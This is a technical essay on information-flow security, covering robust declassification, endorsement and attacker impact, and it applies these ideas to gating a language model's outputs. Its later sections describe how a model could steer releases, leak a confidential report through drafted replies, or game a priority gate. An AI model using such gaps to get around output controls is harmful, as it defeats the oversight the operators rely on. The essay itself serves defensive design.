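This is noninterference "until" adapted to integrity, with the tills' closing as the condition. It assumes that closing time depends only on trusted data, because if the model could make the tills record an early closing, it could open the gate at any time. Menz and colleagues write conditions as locks that a program opens and closes, and they give each lock its own security policy because a lock's state can carry information. In the supermarket, the lock must be a trusted variable.

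A price of one penny satisfies both rules, because it passes through the gate after closing and neither rule limits the amount. A model that the supermarket scores on loaves sold can raise its score by proposing that price. The rules on route and timing exclude no price, even when an optimizer searches all of them. Limiting the amount requires a rule on what may pass, such as a gate that accepts only prices within 10 per cent of today's. Banerjee and colleagues combine all three kinds of rule in the clinic example, where the marked command fixes the place, the conditions fix the time and a separate clause limits the release to the diagnosis.

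The supermarket must also decide how long an approval lasts. If a manager overrides Tuesday's price by hand, the policy must settle whether the system may reapply the model's approved proposal while the gate is closed. Broberg and colleagues use the term "replay" for the equivalent case with secrets, in which a program repeats a release after the policy has withdrawn permission. Of the nine definitions they classify, four forbid replay, four permit it and one leaves the choice open. Replaying the price would undo the manager's correction, so the supermarket would probably want to forbid replay.

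Both rules depend on the policy listing every route. Suppose the model also writes the weekly sales forecast, and another program uses the forecast to adjust prices overnight. The model can lower the price of bread by forecasting poor sales, without sending anything to the gate. If the policy permits flows from the model to the forecast and from the forecast to the price, intransitive noninterference accepts this route, just as it accepts the gate. Nontransitive noninterference rejects it because the model has no direct permission to influence the price. It would reject the gate for the same reason, so the engineer must exempt only the gate, using an explicit endorsement.

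Like ordinary noninterference, neither property can detect a route that the engineer's model of the system omits. Banerjee and colleagues leave covert channels such as a smart card's power use out of their attack model. In the supermarket, the omitted route could be a member of staff who sees the AI model's poster advertising bread at half price and changes the price to match. The AI model would then have influenced the price even though the pricing program followed every rule.

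## The password checker: keeping an attacker from steering a release

On every login attempt, a password checker releases one fact about a secret, which is whether the guess matches the password. An engineer can limit the release to a yes or a no, confine it to one marked command and allow it only after someone has submitted a guess. An attacker can stay within all three limits and still make the checker test a different secret, such as a colleague's salary. Preventing this takes a rule about who controls the release, the "who" question in Sabelfeld and Sands's list.

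### Ownership labels

One answer is to give every secret an owner and let only the owner release it. Myers and Liskov's decentralized label model takes this approach. Chong and Myers extend the model in *Decentralized Robustness* and write its policies in two forms.

```
owner → readers     (who may read the value)
owner ← writers     (who may have influenced the value)
```

Suppose an administrator owns the stored passwords. The policy `admin → checker` lets only the administrator and the checker read them. The policy `admin ← admin` means that, in the administrator's view, nobody else could have influenced them. If the administrator delegates authority to a deputy, the deputy "acts for" the administrator and may read the passwords too. A value computed from two owners' data carries both owners' policies, and relaxing either policy requires its owner's authority. To tell a visitor whether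 a guess was right, the checker must declassify the result, which requires the administrator's authority.

The checker has the authority to declassify, so the release is permitted whatever the visitor typed. The visitor cannot run the declassify operation but can still affect what the checker runs it on. Myers and colleagues therefore regard access control as weaker than robust declassification. Access control can stop an attacker from declassifying a secret directly, while robust declassification also stops the attacker from influencing a release that someone else is entitled to make.

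### Passive and active attackers

Zdancewic and Myers introduced robust declassification in 2001 for systems modeled as state machines. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, summarize the original requirement that no active attacker may learn more than it would if it changed nothing. They illustrate a violation with one line of code, in which p is public, s is secret, and u is a variable that starts at zero and that the attacker can change.

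```
p := u * s
```

A passive attacker sees p = 0 whatever the secret is. An active attacker sets u to 1 and reads the secret from p.

The property makes a program easier to review. If no attack can change what the program releases, the reviewer only has to check that the releases are acceptable when the attacker does nothing.

Between 2004 and 2006, Myers and colleagues restated the property for programs in a small programming language. They represent the trusted code as a program with holes, written [•], which the attacker fills with code. A passive attacker leaves the original untrusted code in place, and an active attacker replaces some of it. In the 2001 version, untrusted code entered the system only during an attack, but in this version it is present from the start, which suits a login page that takes input from strangers.

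In what Myers and colleagues call a fair attack, the attacker's code may read and write only public, untrusted variables and may not contain a declassify operation. Without such limits, the attacker could fill a hole with a command that prints the password, and no trusted program would be secure. With them, the question is only whether an attacker can exploit a flaw in the trusted code. The proofs also cover a wider class of attacks, which may handle untrusted secrets but not publish them.

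### Comparing four runs

Let C[a](s) be the run of program C that starts in state s with the attack a in its holes. The program has robust declassification when

```
for all states s and t, and all attacks a and b:
   if C[a](s) ≈_L C[a](t)   then   C[b](s) ≈_L C[b](t)
```

The definition requires that if an attacker cannot tell two secrets apart with one attack, they cannot do so with any other. It compares four runs, one for each pairing of two secrets with two attacks, whereas noninterference compares two. The comparison under the first attack holds only if both runs finish. The comparison under the second also holds if either run never finishes, because Myers and colleagues ignore anything an observer could learn from a program that hangs.

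Comparing each attack with an attacker who does nothing is not enough. Myers and colleagues show why with a program in which x and y are public, z is secret and the attacker can change x.

```
x := 1
[•]
while x > 0 do skip
if x = 0 then y := declassify(z)
```

If the attacker does nothing, the program loops forever, so there is no finished run to compare against. But the formula covers every pair of attacks, including the pair in which one sets x to −1 and the other sets it to 0. The program finishes without releasing anything when x is −1 and publishes z when x is 0. The attacker therefore controls whether the release happens, so the program fails the test.

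### Laundering a secret through the checker

Myers and colleagues apply the definition to a password checker of the kind used in the Unix operating system. The system stores a hash of each password, and at login it hashes the guess and compares the two hashes. Their attack feeds the checker a secret x that has nothing to do with logging in. In simplified form, the program is

```
[•]
match := declassify(hash(x) = hash(guess))
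if match then z := 1 else z := 0
```

The attacker controls the variable guess and can read z. Take two possible values of the secret, 2 and 3, and two attacks, one that sets the guess to 0 and one that sets it to 2. The four runs end with these values of z:

| | Attack one: guess = 0 | Attack two: guess = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret x = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Secret x = 3 | 0 | 0 |

Attack one produces the same result for both secrets, but attack two produces different results, which lets the attacker tell the secrets apart. The program therefore violates robust declassification.

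Myers and colleagues point out that a typical intransitive noninterference model accepts this program. The secret reaches the public variable through the trusted checker, which is permitted, and the model does not track where the guess came from. The shop program that logs four digits of a credit card number has a similar flaw when the customer can choose the digits, and robust declassification would reject it too.

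An attacker could also try to launder data through a procedure for changing passwords, which hashes the new password and makes the hash public. If the attacker could substitute someone's salary for the new password, the procedure would release a hash of the salary, and the attacker could test guesses against it. Myers and colleagues block this by requiring both the old and the new password to be trusted data, which the attacker cannot control. Both matter because the old password determines whether the change goes ahead and the new one determines what the procedure hashes.

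### The typing rule

A compiler cannot check the formula by trying every pair of attacks, so Myers and colleagues give it a type system. The type system's rule for declassification depends on the label of the expression e and the label of the program counter, pc, which records what has influenced the program's path to the current line.

```
x := declassify(e)   is allowed only if
   e is trusted   and   pc is trusted
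```

The rule also requires x to be at least as secret as the declassified value and no more trusted. The first condition above keeps an attacker from influencing what the program releases, and the second keeps an attacker from influencing whether it releases anything. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) divides robust declassification in the same way, into the choice of what to disclose and the decision to disclose it.

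Zdancewic's earlier type system checked only the program counter. Myers and colleagues show what this misses with a program in which an untrusted switch selects one of two secrets.

```
[•]
if switch then y := salary1 else y := salary2
w := declassify(y)
```

The last line runs every time, so the attacker can't influence whether a release happens. But an attacker who can overwrite the switch can choose which salary the program publishes. The newer rule rejects the program because the switch makes y untrusted.

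A separate rule forbids holes inside a branch that depends on a secret. Otherwise the attacker could learn the secret by noticing whether the code in the hole ran. Myers and colleagues prove that every program the type system accepts has robust declassification. Like most type systems, it rejects some harmless programs, such as one that declassifies h + 0 × guess, where the guess makes no difference to the result.

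The rule rejects both the laundering attack and an ordinary login page because the guess is untrusted in each. If x in the earlier program is the real password, the four runs give the same table, and the formula does not distinguish the release the designer wanted from the one the designer did not. Strict robustness therefore permits a password checker only when the guesses come from a trusted source. To accept guesses from strangers, the programmer has to endorse them, which leaves a weaker guarantee called qualified robustness.

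### Leaks that the attacker cannot affect

Robust declassification does not limit leaks that happen regardless of what the attacker does. The following program satisfies both the formula and the typing rule.

```
[•]
notice := declassify(password)
```

A program that publishes the password every time it runs is robust, because no attack can make it reveal more. Myers and colleagues say that robustness is not meant to settle whether a release is secure, and that it is still useful to specify what may be released. A rule such as delimited release could limit the program to releasing the result of a single comparison. Robustness would then prevent an attacker from choosing which secret the program compares.

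The four-run formula can also be too strict. Kanniwadi and Myers discuss a program in which s is a secret truth value, p is public, and the attacker controls u1 and u2, which both start at zero.

```
if s then p := u1 else p := 1 - u2
```

A passive attacker already learns the secret s, because p ends as 0 when s is true and 1 when it is false. If the attacker sets u2 to 1, p ends as 0 in both cases and the attacker learns nothing. No attacker learns more than the passive one, but the formula still rejects the program because one attack reveals s and another doesn't. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) calls the failed attack inept, meaning that the attacker makes the program reveal less than intended, and adds conditions to exclude such cases.

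Kanniwadi and Myers avoid the extra conditions by changing the definition. They borrow a method from cryptography that compares a powerful "real" attacker with a weaker "ideal" one. A program has robust declassification if, for every real attacker, some passive attacker can produce the same trusted outputs and leak the same information. In the example with u1 and u2, a passive attacker can read p, work out s, and then reproduce anything an active attacker would have leaked. In p := u * s, no passive attacker can reproduce the leak, because p is always zero when the attacker doesn't change u.

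Myers and colleagues also leave a gap around timing. They assume that the attacker cannot observe how long a program runs, and their attacker can stop a release altogether by filling a hole with an endless loop. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) broadens the property so that an attacker may not influence the content or timing of a release.

The definition also fixes a single attacker in advance, which is awkward when several parties distrust one another. Chong and Myers consider an auction in which Alice worries that Bob could have her bid released early, or swap in her credit card number so that it is released instead. Bob has the same worries about Alice, and both may distrust the auctioneer. Ownership labels help because their policies show, for any two parties, what the first believes the second can read and change. Chong and Myers use this to define robustness against every party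 at once, and have built the corresponding checks into the Jif programming language.

### A checker that resists repeated guessing

Visitors can usually try more than one password, which is a danger even when the checker tests the right secret. Gouni, Pfenning and Aldrich (2026) argue in *The Duality of Information Flow* that endorsing the guess does little to reduce this danger. Once a programmer endorses a visitor's guess, the older systems treat it as trusted and allow the release, and they do so for each of 10,000 guesses at a four-digit code.

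Gouni and colleagues instead attach the restriction to the answer. Their types can mark a value with something it depends on, such as [secret], or with something it must not mix with, such as ![untrusted]. The password checker has the type

```
check : string -> ![untrusted] bool
```

The password checker takes a guess and returns yes or no. The answer is no longer marked secret, but the program may not combine it with untrusted data. A visitor's guess is untrusted, so checking it creates a conflict. The compiler may report an error, but the security guarantee does not depend on the error being reported. Gouni and colleagues prove that the parts of the program without a conflict behave the same whichever answer the checker gave.

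The program must remove the restriction before it can use the answer, and the only function that removes it limits how often it will run.

```
rate_limit { check user_input }
```

If the limit is five calls an hour, trying all 10,000 codes takes 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. Without a limit, a program making a thousand guesses a second would need ten seconds.

This protection depends on code that type checking does not cover. The type of rate_limit shows that it removes the restriction but doesn't guarantee that it counts calls correctly. Callers also decide how much to put inside a single call. This lets them allow a few quick attempts before a lockout, but a loop of 10,000 guesses inside one call would defeat the limit. Gouni and colleagues note that somebody must check for this.

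Their approach also simplifies the mathematics. Earlier definitions need four runs of a program, partly because its sensitive releases have to be identified from its behaviour. Here the types mark the restricted values, and the proof compares only two runs. Gouni and colleagues checked the proof with the Lean proof assistant.

### A language model at the help desk

Robust declassification can keep an AI system from steering a release if the engineer treats the system as the attacker. For example, a company's help desk might use a language model to talk to employees who have forgotten their passwords. The program would then show a temporary password to the employee whose badge is in the reader.

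```
[the model talks to the employee]
if badge_ok and resets_today < 3 then
   screen := declassify(temp_password)
```

The hole stands for whatever the model does. The badge reader sets badge_ok, trusted code counts the day's resets, and temp_password belongs to the badge holder. All of these are trusted, so the program satisfies the typing rule. The rule rejects three changes that a designer might make to create a friendlier help desk.

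| Change | What the model could do | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model judges whether the employee is genuine | Open the gate | pc is trusted |
| The model may raise the daily limit | Move the gate's limit | pc is trusted |
| The model supplies the employee's name | Choose whose password goes out | e is trusted |

The formula shows what is wrong with the last change. Suppose two states differ only in Bob's temporary password. If the model names Ann, the screen shows Ann's password in both states. If it names Bob, the screen differs between them, so the model's output affects whether the screen distinguishes the two secrets.

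In the original program, the result is the same for every conversation the model could have, so a caller gains nothing by persuading the model to help a thief, even by using an optimizer to find the most persuasive wording. The model can still prevent a release by never ending the conversation, because the property does not require the program to finish. A time limit in trusted code would fix that.

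The guarantee also depends on the model having no other means of publishing secrets. A model that can read the whole table of temporary passwords can type one into the chat. Myers and colleagues exclude such attacks by assumption, so the engineer has to make the assumption true, either by keeping the table away from the model or by treating everything the model writes as secret.

### Outputs that the model writes itself

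Suppose the company also wants the model to set each help-desk ticket's priority to low, normal or urgent. Technicians rely on the priority, so it is a trusted variable, and it is the designated variable that the model's output may affect. No version of strict robustness can allow the model to set it.

The type system of Myers and colleagues rules it out directly. They prove that declassification leaves the integrity half of noninterference intact, because the operation changes a value's confidentiality and never its integrity. In every program that passes the type check, trusted variables end with the same values whatever the untrusted data is. If D(a, s) is the priority that results from the model's output a and the trusted state s, then

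```
for all outputs a and b, and all trusted states s:   D(a, s) = D(b, s)
```

The program passes the check only if the priority doesn't depend on the model's output, and then the output is of no use to the company.

Kanniwadi and Myers's definition leads to the same conclusion. It requires that for every attacker, some passive attacker produces the same behaviour, including the same trusted outputs. A passive model reads the employee's complaint but writes nothing, so no passive model can match a real model that can change a ticket from normal to urgent.

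The original four-run formula accepts the ticket program, but only because the formula applies only to secrets and the ticket contains none. It would also accept a program that copied the model's text into the priority field without any check, so passing this test is not evidence that the model's influence is acceptable.

Reducing an output's influence is not enough to meet the requirement, because a single pair of outputs that lead to different priorities violates it. A gate that accepts only "normal" and "urgent" still allows such a pair, and so does one that accepts a single yes or no, so both fail just as free text does.

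The same difficulty arises when the output is a release. Suppose the model reads a confidential fault report and drafts a reply to an outside supplier. The draft is secret because the model has read the report, and untrusted because the model wrote it. It could promise to call back tomorrow, which would reveal nothing about the report, or it could repeat the report word for word. A program that declassifies whatever draft arrives therefore violates robustness, because the untrusted draft determines what the supplier learns. To satisfy robustness, trusted code would have to choose the contents of the reply.

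Labelling all of the model's output as trusted would let both programs pass the type check, but it would also remove the protection the engineer wanted. The theorem assumes that no attacker can influence trusted data, and nobody can guarantee that for a model's output.

The exception must be explicit and limited to the value the model may supply. Endorsement is meant for this, and recent designs for language-model agents use it this way. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) keeps a model's proposal untrusted until trusted code has validated it. The endorse operation in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) weakens noninterference for integrity by design, while preserving it for confidentiality. Robust declassification can still protect the secrets around such an exception, provided the model cannot influence when a release happens or which secret it concerns.

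## Buying information: letting an untrusted party choose

Some programs exist to let a stranger choose. Myers and colleagues describe an application in which untrusted users select and buy information, and the provider doesn't care which item they select as long as they pay. With two items and no payment step, the program is

```
[•]
if pick = 1 then screen := declassify(item1)
else screen := declassify(item2)
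```

The customer's code fills the hole and sets pick, which is public and untrusted. Both items are secret and trusted, and screen is public and trusted.

This program violates robust declassification. Suppose item1 is 5, and item2 is either 7 or 9. A customer who sets pick to 1 sees 5 in both cases, so cannot tell them apart. A customer who sets pick to 2 sees 7 or 9. One attack distinguishes the two secrets and another does not, so the program fails the four-run formula. The customer does control the release, but the formula cannot express that the provider accepts either outcome.

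Of the classical examples, the shop comes closest to an AI system that picks a permitted output. Trusted code fixes the options, an untrusted customer picks one, and the program exists to act on that pick. The help-desk model that sets a ticket's priority to low, normal or urgent has the same role as the customer. In the other examples, nobody chooses anything when a company publishes an average salary, and a visitor who makes a password checker test a salary is abusing it. The shop also violates noninterference for integrity, as the ticket program does, because the screen is a trusted variable whose final value depends on an untrusted one.

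### Qualified robustness

Myers and colleagues accommodate the shop with a weaker property, qualified robustness. The programmer first marks the customer's choice with an endorse operation.

```
[•]
choice := endorse(pick)
if choice = 1 then screen := declassify(item1)
else screen := declassify(item2)
```

Like `declassify`, `endorse` changes only a label, so `choice` holds the same number as `pick` but is trusted. By writing `endorse`, the programmer declares that untrusted code may affect this value and that the real security policy does not depend on the value.

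The definition then treats the endorsed value as arbitrary. Even if the customer always sets pick to 1, the security test includes runs in which choice is 1, 2, −7 or anything else. A starting state therefore produces a set of possible runs instead of one. Two sets match if every finished run in either set has a counterpart in the other that looks the same to the observer, or if either set contains no finished run.

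Finally, the test applies the robustness formula to these sets. Let Runs(C[a], s) be the set of possible runs of program C from state s with attack a in its holes. The program has qualified robustness when

```
for all states s and t, and all attacks a and b:
   if   Runs(C[a], s) ≈_L Runs(C[a], t)
   then Runs(C[b], s) ≈_L Runs(C[b], t)
```

As before, the comparison under attack a counts only if all the runs finish. The final values of screen for the shop are as follows:

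| | Actual run, pick = 1 | Actual run, pick = 2 | Possible runs in the test, any pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| item2 = 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 or 7 |
| item2 = 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 or 9 |

In the test, the two states produce different sets whatever the customer does, so the "if" part of the formula is never true and the formula holds for them. Two states that agree on both items produce matching sets under every attack, so the formula holds for them too. The shop's program therefore has qualified robustness.

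The type system needs one new rule. For a trusted variable x, it is

```
the compiler accepts   x := endorse(e)   only if
   e is untrusted   and   pc is trusted
```

Here pc is the program-counter label from the declassification rule. Endorsement leaves the secrecy of e unchanged, and the attacker's code may not contain endorse. Myers and colleagues prove that every program the extended type system accepts has qualified robustness. They also prove that a program that endorses data but declassifies none still satisfies noninterference for secrets, so endorsement endangers a secret only when the program also declassifies, for example when an endorsed value selects what the program releases.

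### Who decides to endorse

The condition on pc rules out programs like the following, where the attacker controls x and z, w is the secret, and y and v are public and trusted.

```
[•]
if x then y := endorse(z)
if y then v := declassify(w)
```

Suppose y starts at 0 and the secret is either 2 or 3. If the attacker sets x to 0, the program endorses nothing, so y remains 0 and the secret stays hidden. If the attacker sets x to 1, the test lets y take any value, including values that trigger the release, and the possible runs differ depending on whether the secret is 2 or 3. The program therefore does not satisfy the formula. The compiler rejects it because an untrusted variable determines whether the endorsement runs.

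An attacker gains little in this small program, since leaving y at 0 has the same effect as endorsing a 0. The rule matters more when the endorsement depends on a condition that the attacker ought not to control. Suppose the shop sets choice to 0, meaning no item, and then runs

```
if paid then choice := endorse(pick)
```

The provider accepts any choice from a customer who has paid. If customers can write to the variable `paid`, they can get either item without paying.

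The missing protection is the robust endorsement that Sabelfeld and Sands propose, which keeps untrusted data from influencing the decision to endorse. It is less restrictive than robust declassification, which protects both the decision and the value. Endorsement cannot protect the value from untrusted influence, because its purpose is to accept a value from an untrusted party. At an AI gate, robust endorsement lets the model write the proposal but not influence whether the gate considers it.

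Askarov and Myers later turned this idea into a formal integrity property based on attacker impact, the set of attacks that have the same effect on trusted variables. Their property requires that attacks with the same effect so far also have the same next effect, unless the program has endorsed different values under them. For a trusted t and untrusted u, u1 and u2, the type system that enforces the property accepts `t := endorse(u)` but rejects `t := u` and `if u1 then t := endorse(u2)`.

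### Accepting every value

The endorse operation does not check the value it endorses. It is safe only if the policy's author would accept every value the untrusted party could supply.

```
for every value a that the party could supply,
and every trusted state s in which the endorsement runs:
   the author accepts the effect of a in s
```

None of the formal definitions includes this condition. The author has to establish it separately, by going through the possible values and their effects.

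Myers and colleagues use the game of Battleship as an example of letting an untrusted party choose what is released. Each player hides ships on a grid, and the opponent picks one square at a time to fire at. The program must reveal whether each shot hit, so it endorses the opponent's choice of square. The endorsement is justified because any move is acceptable, which a programmer could check on a board of 100 squares by considering each square. But the program endorses a new move every turn, and after 100 different shots the opponent has seen the whole board. That is acceptable in Battleship, but not in the shop that logged any four digits of a credit card number per purchase, where repeated purchases could expose the whole number. The programmer must therefore accept every sequence of values that the party could supply, as well as each value separately.

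The condition separates two versions of the information shop. In the first, a market research firm sells a report on tea and a report on coffee to anyone, at the same price. Picking 1 buys the tea report, and picking any other number, including 2, −7 or 3,000, buys the coffee report. The firm accepts either sale, so the endorsement is sound whether customers choose by interest, by tossing a coin or on a competitor's instructions.

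In the second version, item2 is the raw file behind the coffee report, with the names and addresses of the people interviewed, which the firm never meant to sell to strangers. The program is the same, and it still has qualified robustness and passes the type check, because neither depends on what the items contain. A customer can now get the file by sending any number except 1, even by mistake. With the endorsement, the programmer declared that the firm didn't mind which item a customer chose, and this was false. Removing the file from the program would correct the error.

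Whether a purchase is acceptable can also depend on the program's state. Suppose the first item costs 50 and the second costs 5,000, but the program checks only that the customer has paid 50. A customer who has paid 50 could then choose the second item, which is acceptable only for a customer who has paid 5,000. Trusted code can prevent this by looking up the price of the endorsed choice and comparing it with the payment before releasing anything.

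The same applies to the help desk. Its gate allows only three priorities, but the company would probably not accept "low" for a ticket that reports smoke in the server room. If so, the company has not met the condition for that ticket. The gate does make the author's task easier, since checking three priorities against each kind of ticket takes less work than checking every text the model could write.

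The programmer can also limit what an untrusted party may influence by endorsing less. In one of Askarov and Myers's examples, a program compares an untrusted number with a secret, endorses the result and publishes it. Their definition rejects the program if it then compares the same number with another secret and publishes that result. If the program endorses the number itself, the definition allows it to publish both results.

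Myers and colleagues' password example shows how an endorsement can allow a laundering attack. The strict version of their password-changing program prevented this attack by accepting only trusted data. The revised version endorses the old and new passwords, on the assumption that checking the old password gives enough assurance. An employee who knows their own password will pass that check. If the employee can also make the new-password variable hold a colleague's salary, the attack will succeed, even though the revised program has qualified robustness. "Every value" therefore includes values that the untrusted party can copy but cannot read.

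### A test for 42

Myers and colleagues use the following program to show a technical flaw in treating an endorsed value as arbitrary. The attacker controls y and z, w is secret, and v is public and starts at 0.

```
[•]
y := y mod 2
x := endorse(y)
if x > 42 then v := declassify(w)
if z then v := declassify(w)
```

The second line reduces y to 0 or 1, so x never exceeds 42 and the fourth line never releases anything. The last line releases the secret whenever the attacker sets z to 1. The program is insecure because the attacker controls that release.

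The test, however, allows x to be any number, including 43, so in some of the runs it considers, the fourth line releases the secret. The final values of v are

| | Actual run, z = 0 | Actual run, z = 1 | Test, z = 0 | Test, z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret w = 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 or 2 | 2 |
| Secret w = 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 or 3 | 3 |

In the actual runs, setting z to 0 hides the difference between the secrets and setting z to 1 reveals it, which violates robustness. In the test, the possible runs differ under both attacks, so the "if" part of the formula is never true and the program passes. Without the dead fourth line, the test would correctly reject the program.

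This is another case of occlusion, and Sabelfeld and Sands list qualified robustness among the definitions affected by it. The type system is stricter than the definition and rejects the program because the untrusted variable z controls the last declassification.

A release that does run can mask a leak in the same way. Suppose the shop's program has a final line that also displays item2 whenever the customer sets a variable called bonus. A customer could then choose item1 and receive both items. The shop already releases item2 in some possible runs, so under every attack, states with different values of item2 fail to match. The definition therefore accepts the extra line, but the type system again rejects it.

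Myers and colleagues observe that the arbitrary value does no harm if the attacker can act immediately before each endorsement. The test would then cover only values the attacker can really set, including y = 43. In their program, a line between the attacker's code and the endorsement reduces y to 0 or 1. An AI gate usually restricts the model's output in the same way before it is endorsed. The gate for pay rises, for instance, turns the model's text into 0, 2, 4 or 6 per cent. If the program endorses the result, the test will cover rises of 43 per cent, and a branch that handles such rises could mask a real leak. Endorsing the raw text before the gate checks it would avoid this, but later code could then treat the whole text as trusted.

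Askarov and Myers call the arbitrary value somewhat ad hoc and replace it. In their definition, the program runs normally and keeps a record of each endorsed value. The test takes one attack that leads to a release and excludes every attack that endorsed a different value before the release. The remaining attacks must all lead to the same release, except those that only stop the program from progressing.

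In the shop, the new definition compares a customer who picks 1 only with others who pick 1, and all of them see the same item. In the program with the test for 42, an attacker can endorse 0 and set z to either 0 or 1. Both attacks endorse the same value but only one releases the secret, so the new definition rejects the program. It also covers programs that never finish, such as the server behind a web shop. The earlier definitions accept such programs automatically.

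### Possible choices and likely ones

The sets in qualified robustness record which runs are possible but not how likely they are, so the test cannot distinguish a customer who always picks item2 from one who tosses a coin. The difference doesn't matter to a firm that is equally willing to sell either report, but it does if the policy's author allowed a choice expecting it to vary. For example, a help desk may let the model mark tickets urgent because it expects about one in twenty to deserve it. A model that marks every ticket urgent passes the same test, although technicians could no longer use the priority to decide what to do first. If an optimizer scores best with one particular value, it may send that value every time.

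Ignoring likelihood can also hide a leak. For example, under strict robustness, a program could not release the model's reply to a supplier about a confidential fault report. A programmer might try to get around this restriction by endorsing the reply first.

```
[the model reads the report and writes draft]
checked := endorse(draft)
reply := declassify(checked)
```

Nothing has checked the value named `checked`. In the test, the draft could be any text, regardless of what the report contains, so every report produces the same set of possible replies. The program has qualified robustness and passes the type check, even though in actual use the model could copy the report word for word into every reply.

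Askarov and Myers mention a standard criticism of possibilistic properties, which depend only on what is possible: they can weaken under refinement. Refinement replaces a program that could do several things with one that does only some of them, as any concrete implementation must. For example, a model that always copies the report reveals all of it, even though the set of all possible replies reveals nothing about it. Their own definition avoids the imaginary values, but it compares only attacks that endorse the same value, so it does not limit which value a sender picks or how often. The policy's author must still be willing to accept the worst permitted value every time.

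### An unsettled relation

Myers and colleagues ask why they treat declassify and endorse so differently if confidentiality and integrity are duals, and they offer two explanations. The first, which Sabelfeld and Sands share, is that both operations are privileged, so they need similar rules rather than dual ones. The second is that integrity is very weak when defined as the strict dual of confidentiality, so strict duality could be expected to give unsatisfactory results. They suggest that giving endorse, but not declassify, an arbitrary result compensates for the difference. They leave the complete relation between the two operations as a problem for future work.

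Robust declassification uses integrity to limit the release of secrets. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* later introduced its strict dual, transparent endorsement, which uses confidentiality to limit the endorsement of untrusted data. Transparent endorsement forbids a program to endorse a value that the supplier could not have seen. This would stop an employee from supplying a colleague's salary as a new password. The paper combines the two properties into one, nonmalleable information flow.

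The formal treatment was still changing in 2026. Kanniwadi and Myers report that the mathematics behind the original definition of robust declassification does not seem to generalise well to programming languages or to nonmalleable information flow. They apply their comparison of real and ideal attackers to all three properties.

With transparent endorsement, the author must still accept every value. The information shop satisfies transparent endorsement because customers can read their own picks, whether item2 is a report on coffee or a list of the people interviewed.

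## A sealed bid and a dated request: checking before trusting

An ordinary endorsement marks any value it receives as trusted, but most real programs test a value first. A server cleans up a user's text before running it as a database query, and a website accepts a new password only from someone who can supply the old one. Askarov and Myers argue that programming languages should combine the test and the endorsement in one operation, called checked endorsement. This operation first appeared in a web application framework called Swift, and Askarov and Myers were the first to define it formally.

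### A request dated in the past

The main example is a server that holds old data and new data, with the new data embargoed until a set time. Each request carries a time.

```
if request_time >= embargo_time
then return declassify(new_data)
else return old_data
```

The requester sets request_time, so anyone can get the new data early by sending a later time. The server can prevent this by using its own clock. A more permissive policy lets the requester name any past time, for example to see the data as it stood then. Checked endorsement expresses this policy.

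```
endorse(request_time) if request_time <= now
then if request_time >= embargo_time
     then return declassify(new_data)
     else return old_data
else return old_data
```

If the embargo ends at noon, the two programs respond as follows.

| Server's clock | Time in the request | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 09:00 | Old data | Old data |
| 10:00 | 13:00 | New data | Old data |
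| 14:00 | 13:00 | New data | New data |
| 14:00 | 11:00 | Old data | Old data |

The second program releases the new data only if the requested time is no earlier than the embargo time and no later than the clock time, so the clock must have reached the embargo time.

The program trusts request_time only in the branch that runs after the test succeeds, so the policy's author only has to accept the values that pass, not every value the requester could send.

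The author also has to accept whatever the program does when the test fails. In Askarov and Myers's program for changing a password, a wrong guess at the old password adds one to a trusted count of failures, so an attacker who never passes the test can still raise that count.

The type system lets the test use only trusted variables and the values under test. It rejects the following program, in which the attacker controls u1 and u2, and h is secret.

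```
[•]
endorse(u1) if u1 = u2
then low := declassify(u1 < h)
else skip
```

An attacker who sets both u1 and u2 to 5 passes the test and learns whether 5 is less than h, while one who sets u1 to 5 and u2 to 0 fails the test and learns nothing. Since u1 is the same in both cases, the attacker is using u2 to control whether the release happens.

Askarov and Myers prove that, in programs their type system accepts, a checked endorsement is equivalent to ordinary endorsements, first of the test's result and then, if the test succeeded, of the value. The equivalence fails outside the type system. If a programmer rewrites the example above this way, endorsing the result of u1 = u2, the program satisfies the definition for ordinary endorsements because the explicit endorsement hides the attacker's control of the test.

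Checked endorsement lets a program endorse an AI output only when its value meets a condition, which can depend on the situation. For a ticket about smoke in the server room, the help desk's gate could endorse the model's "low" only when the smoke detector there is silent. The type system allows this test because the detector's reading is trusted data. It would not allow a test that searched the ticket for the word "smoke", because the employee who wrote the ticket could control the result, unless the program endorsed the ticket's text too.

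### Measuring the attacker's influence

Askarov and Myers also define two sets that describe an attacker's influence. One of them, attacker control, concerns secrets and contains the attacks that affect what the attacker learns in the same way as the attack actually made. If a program reveals nothing, this set contains every attack, and it shrinks as the attacker's choices begin to affect what the program reveals. In the next program, u is untrusted and the secret h is 7.

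```
[•]
low1 := u < h
low2 := h
```

An attacker who sets u to 5 sees that 5 is less than h. After the first assignment, the control set contains only the attacks that set u below 7. The second assignment reveals h to everyone and doesn't shrink the set further. If the two assignments are swapped, the program publishes h first. The comparison then gives the attacker no new information, so the set contains every attack that reaches that point. Older definitions of robustness do not distinguish the two programs.

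Attacker impact is the counterpart for integrity. For a program C and a starting state s, let T be the list of assignments C has made to trusted variables so far.

```
impact(s, T) = the set of attacks a for which
               the run C[a](s) makes the trusted assignments T
```

A smaller set means more influence, because fewer attacks would have left the trusted variables the same.

In a constructed example, a model controls a greenhouse vent by writing a number from 0 to 7. The gate keeps the vent closed for 0 to 4 and opens it for 5 to 7. The table compares this gate with one that ignores the model and one that gives each number its own vent position.

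| Gate | Impact set if the model writes 2 | Impact set if the model writes 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Always closed | All eight numbers | All eight numbers |
| Closed or open | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Eight positions | 2 | 6 |

If the vent opened after the model wrote 6, an engineer can tell from the gate's code that 5 or 7 would also have opened it and that the other five numbers would have kept it closed. This requires no access to the model's internals. The impact set also depends on the starting state. If the gate keeps the vent closed during frost whatever the model writes, the impact set on a frosty night is all eight numbers.

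The set can shrink as the program continues. Suppose a later line turns on a lamp if the model's number is even. When the model writes 6, the set falls from eight numbers to three once the vent opens, and then to 6 alone once the lamp comes on. If the program endorses only the choice between open and closed, it violates Askarov and Myers's integrity condition. The numbers 5, 6 and 7 all lead to the same endorsed value, so they should have the same effect on the lamp, but only 6 turns it on.

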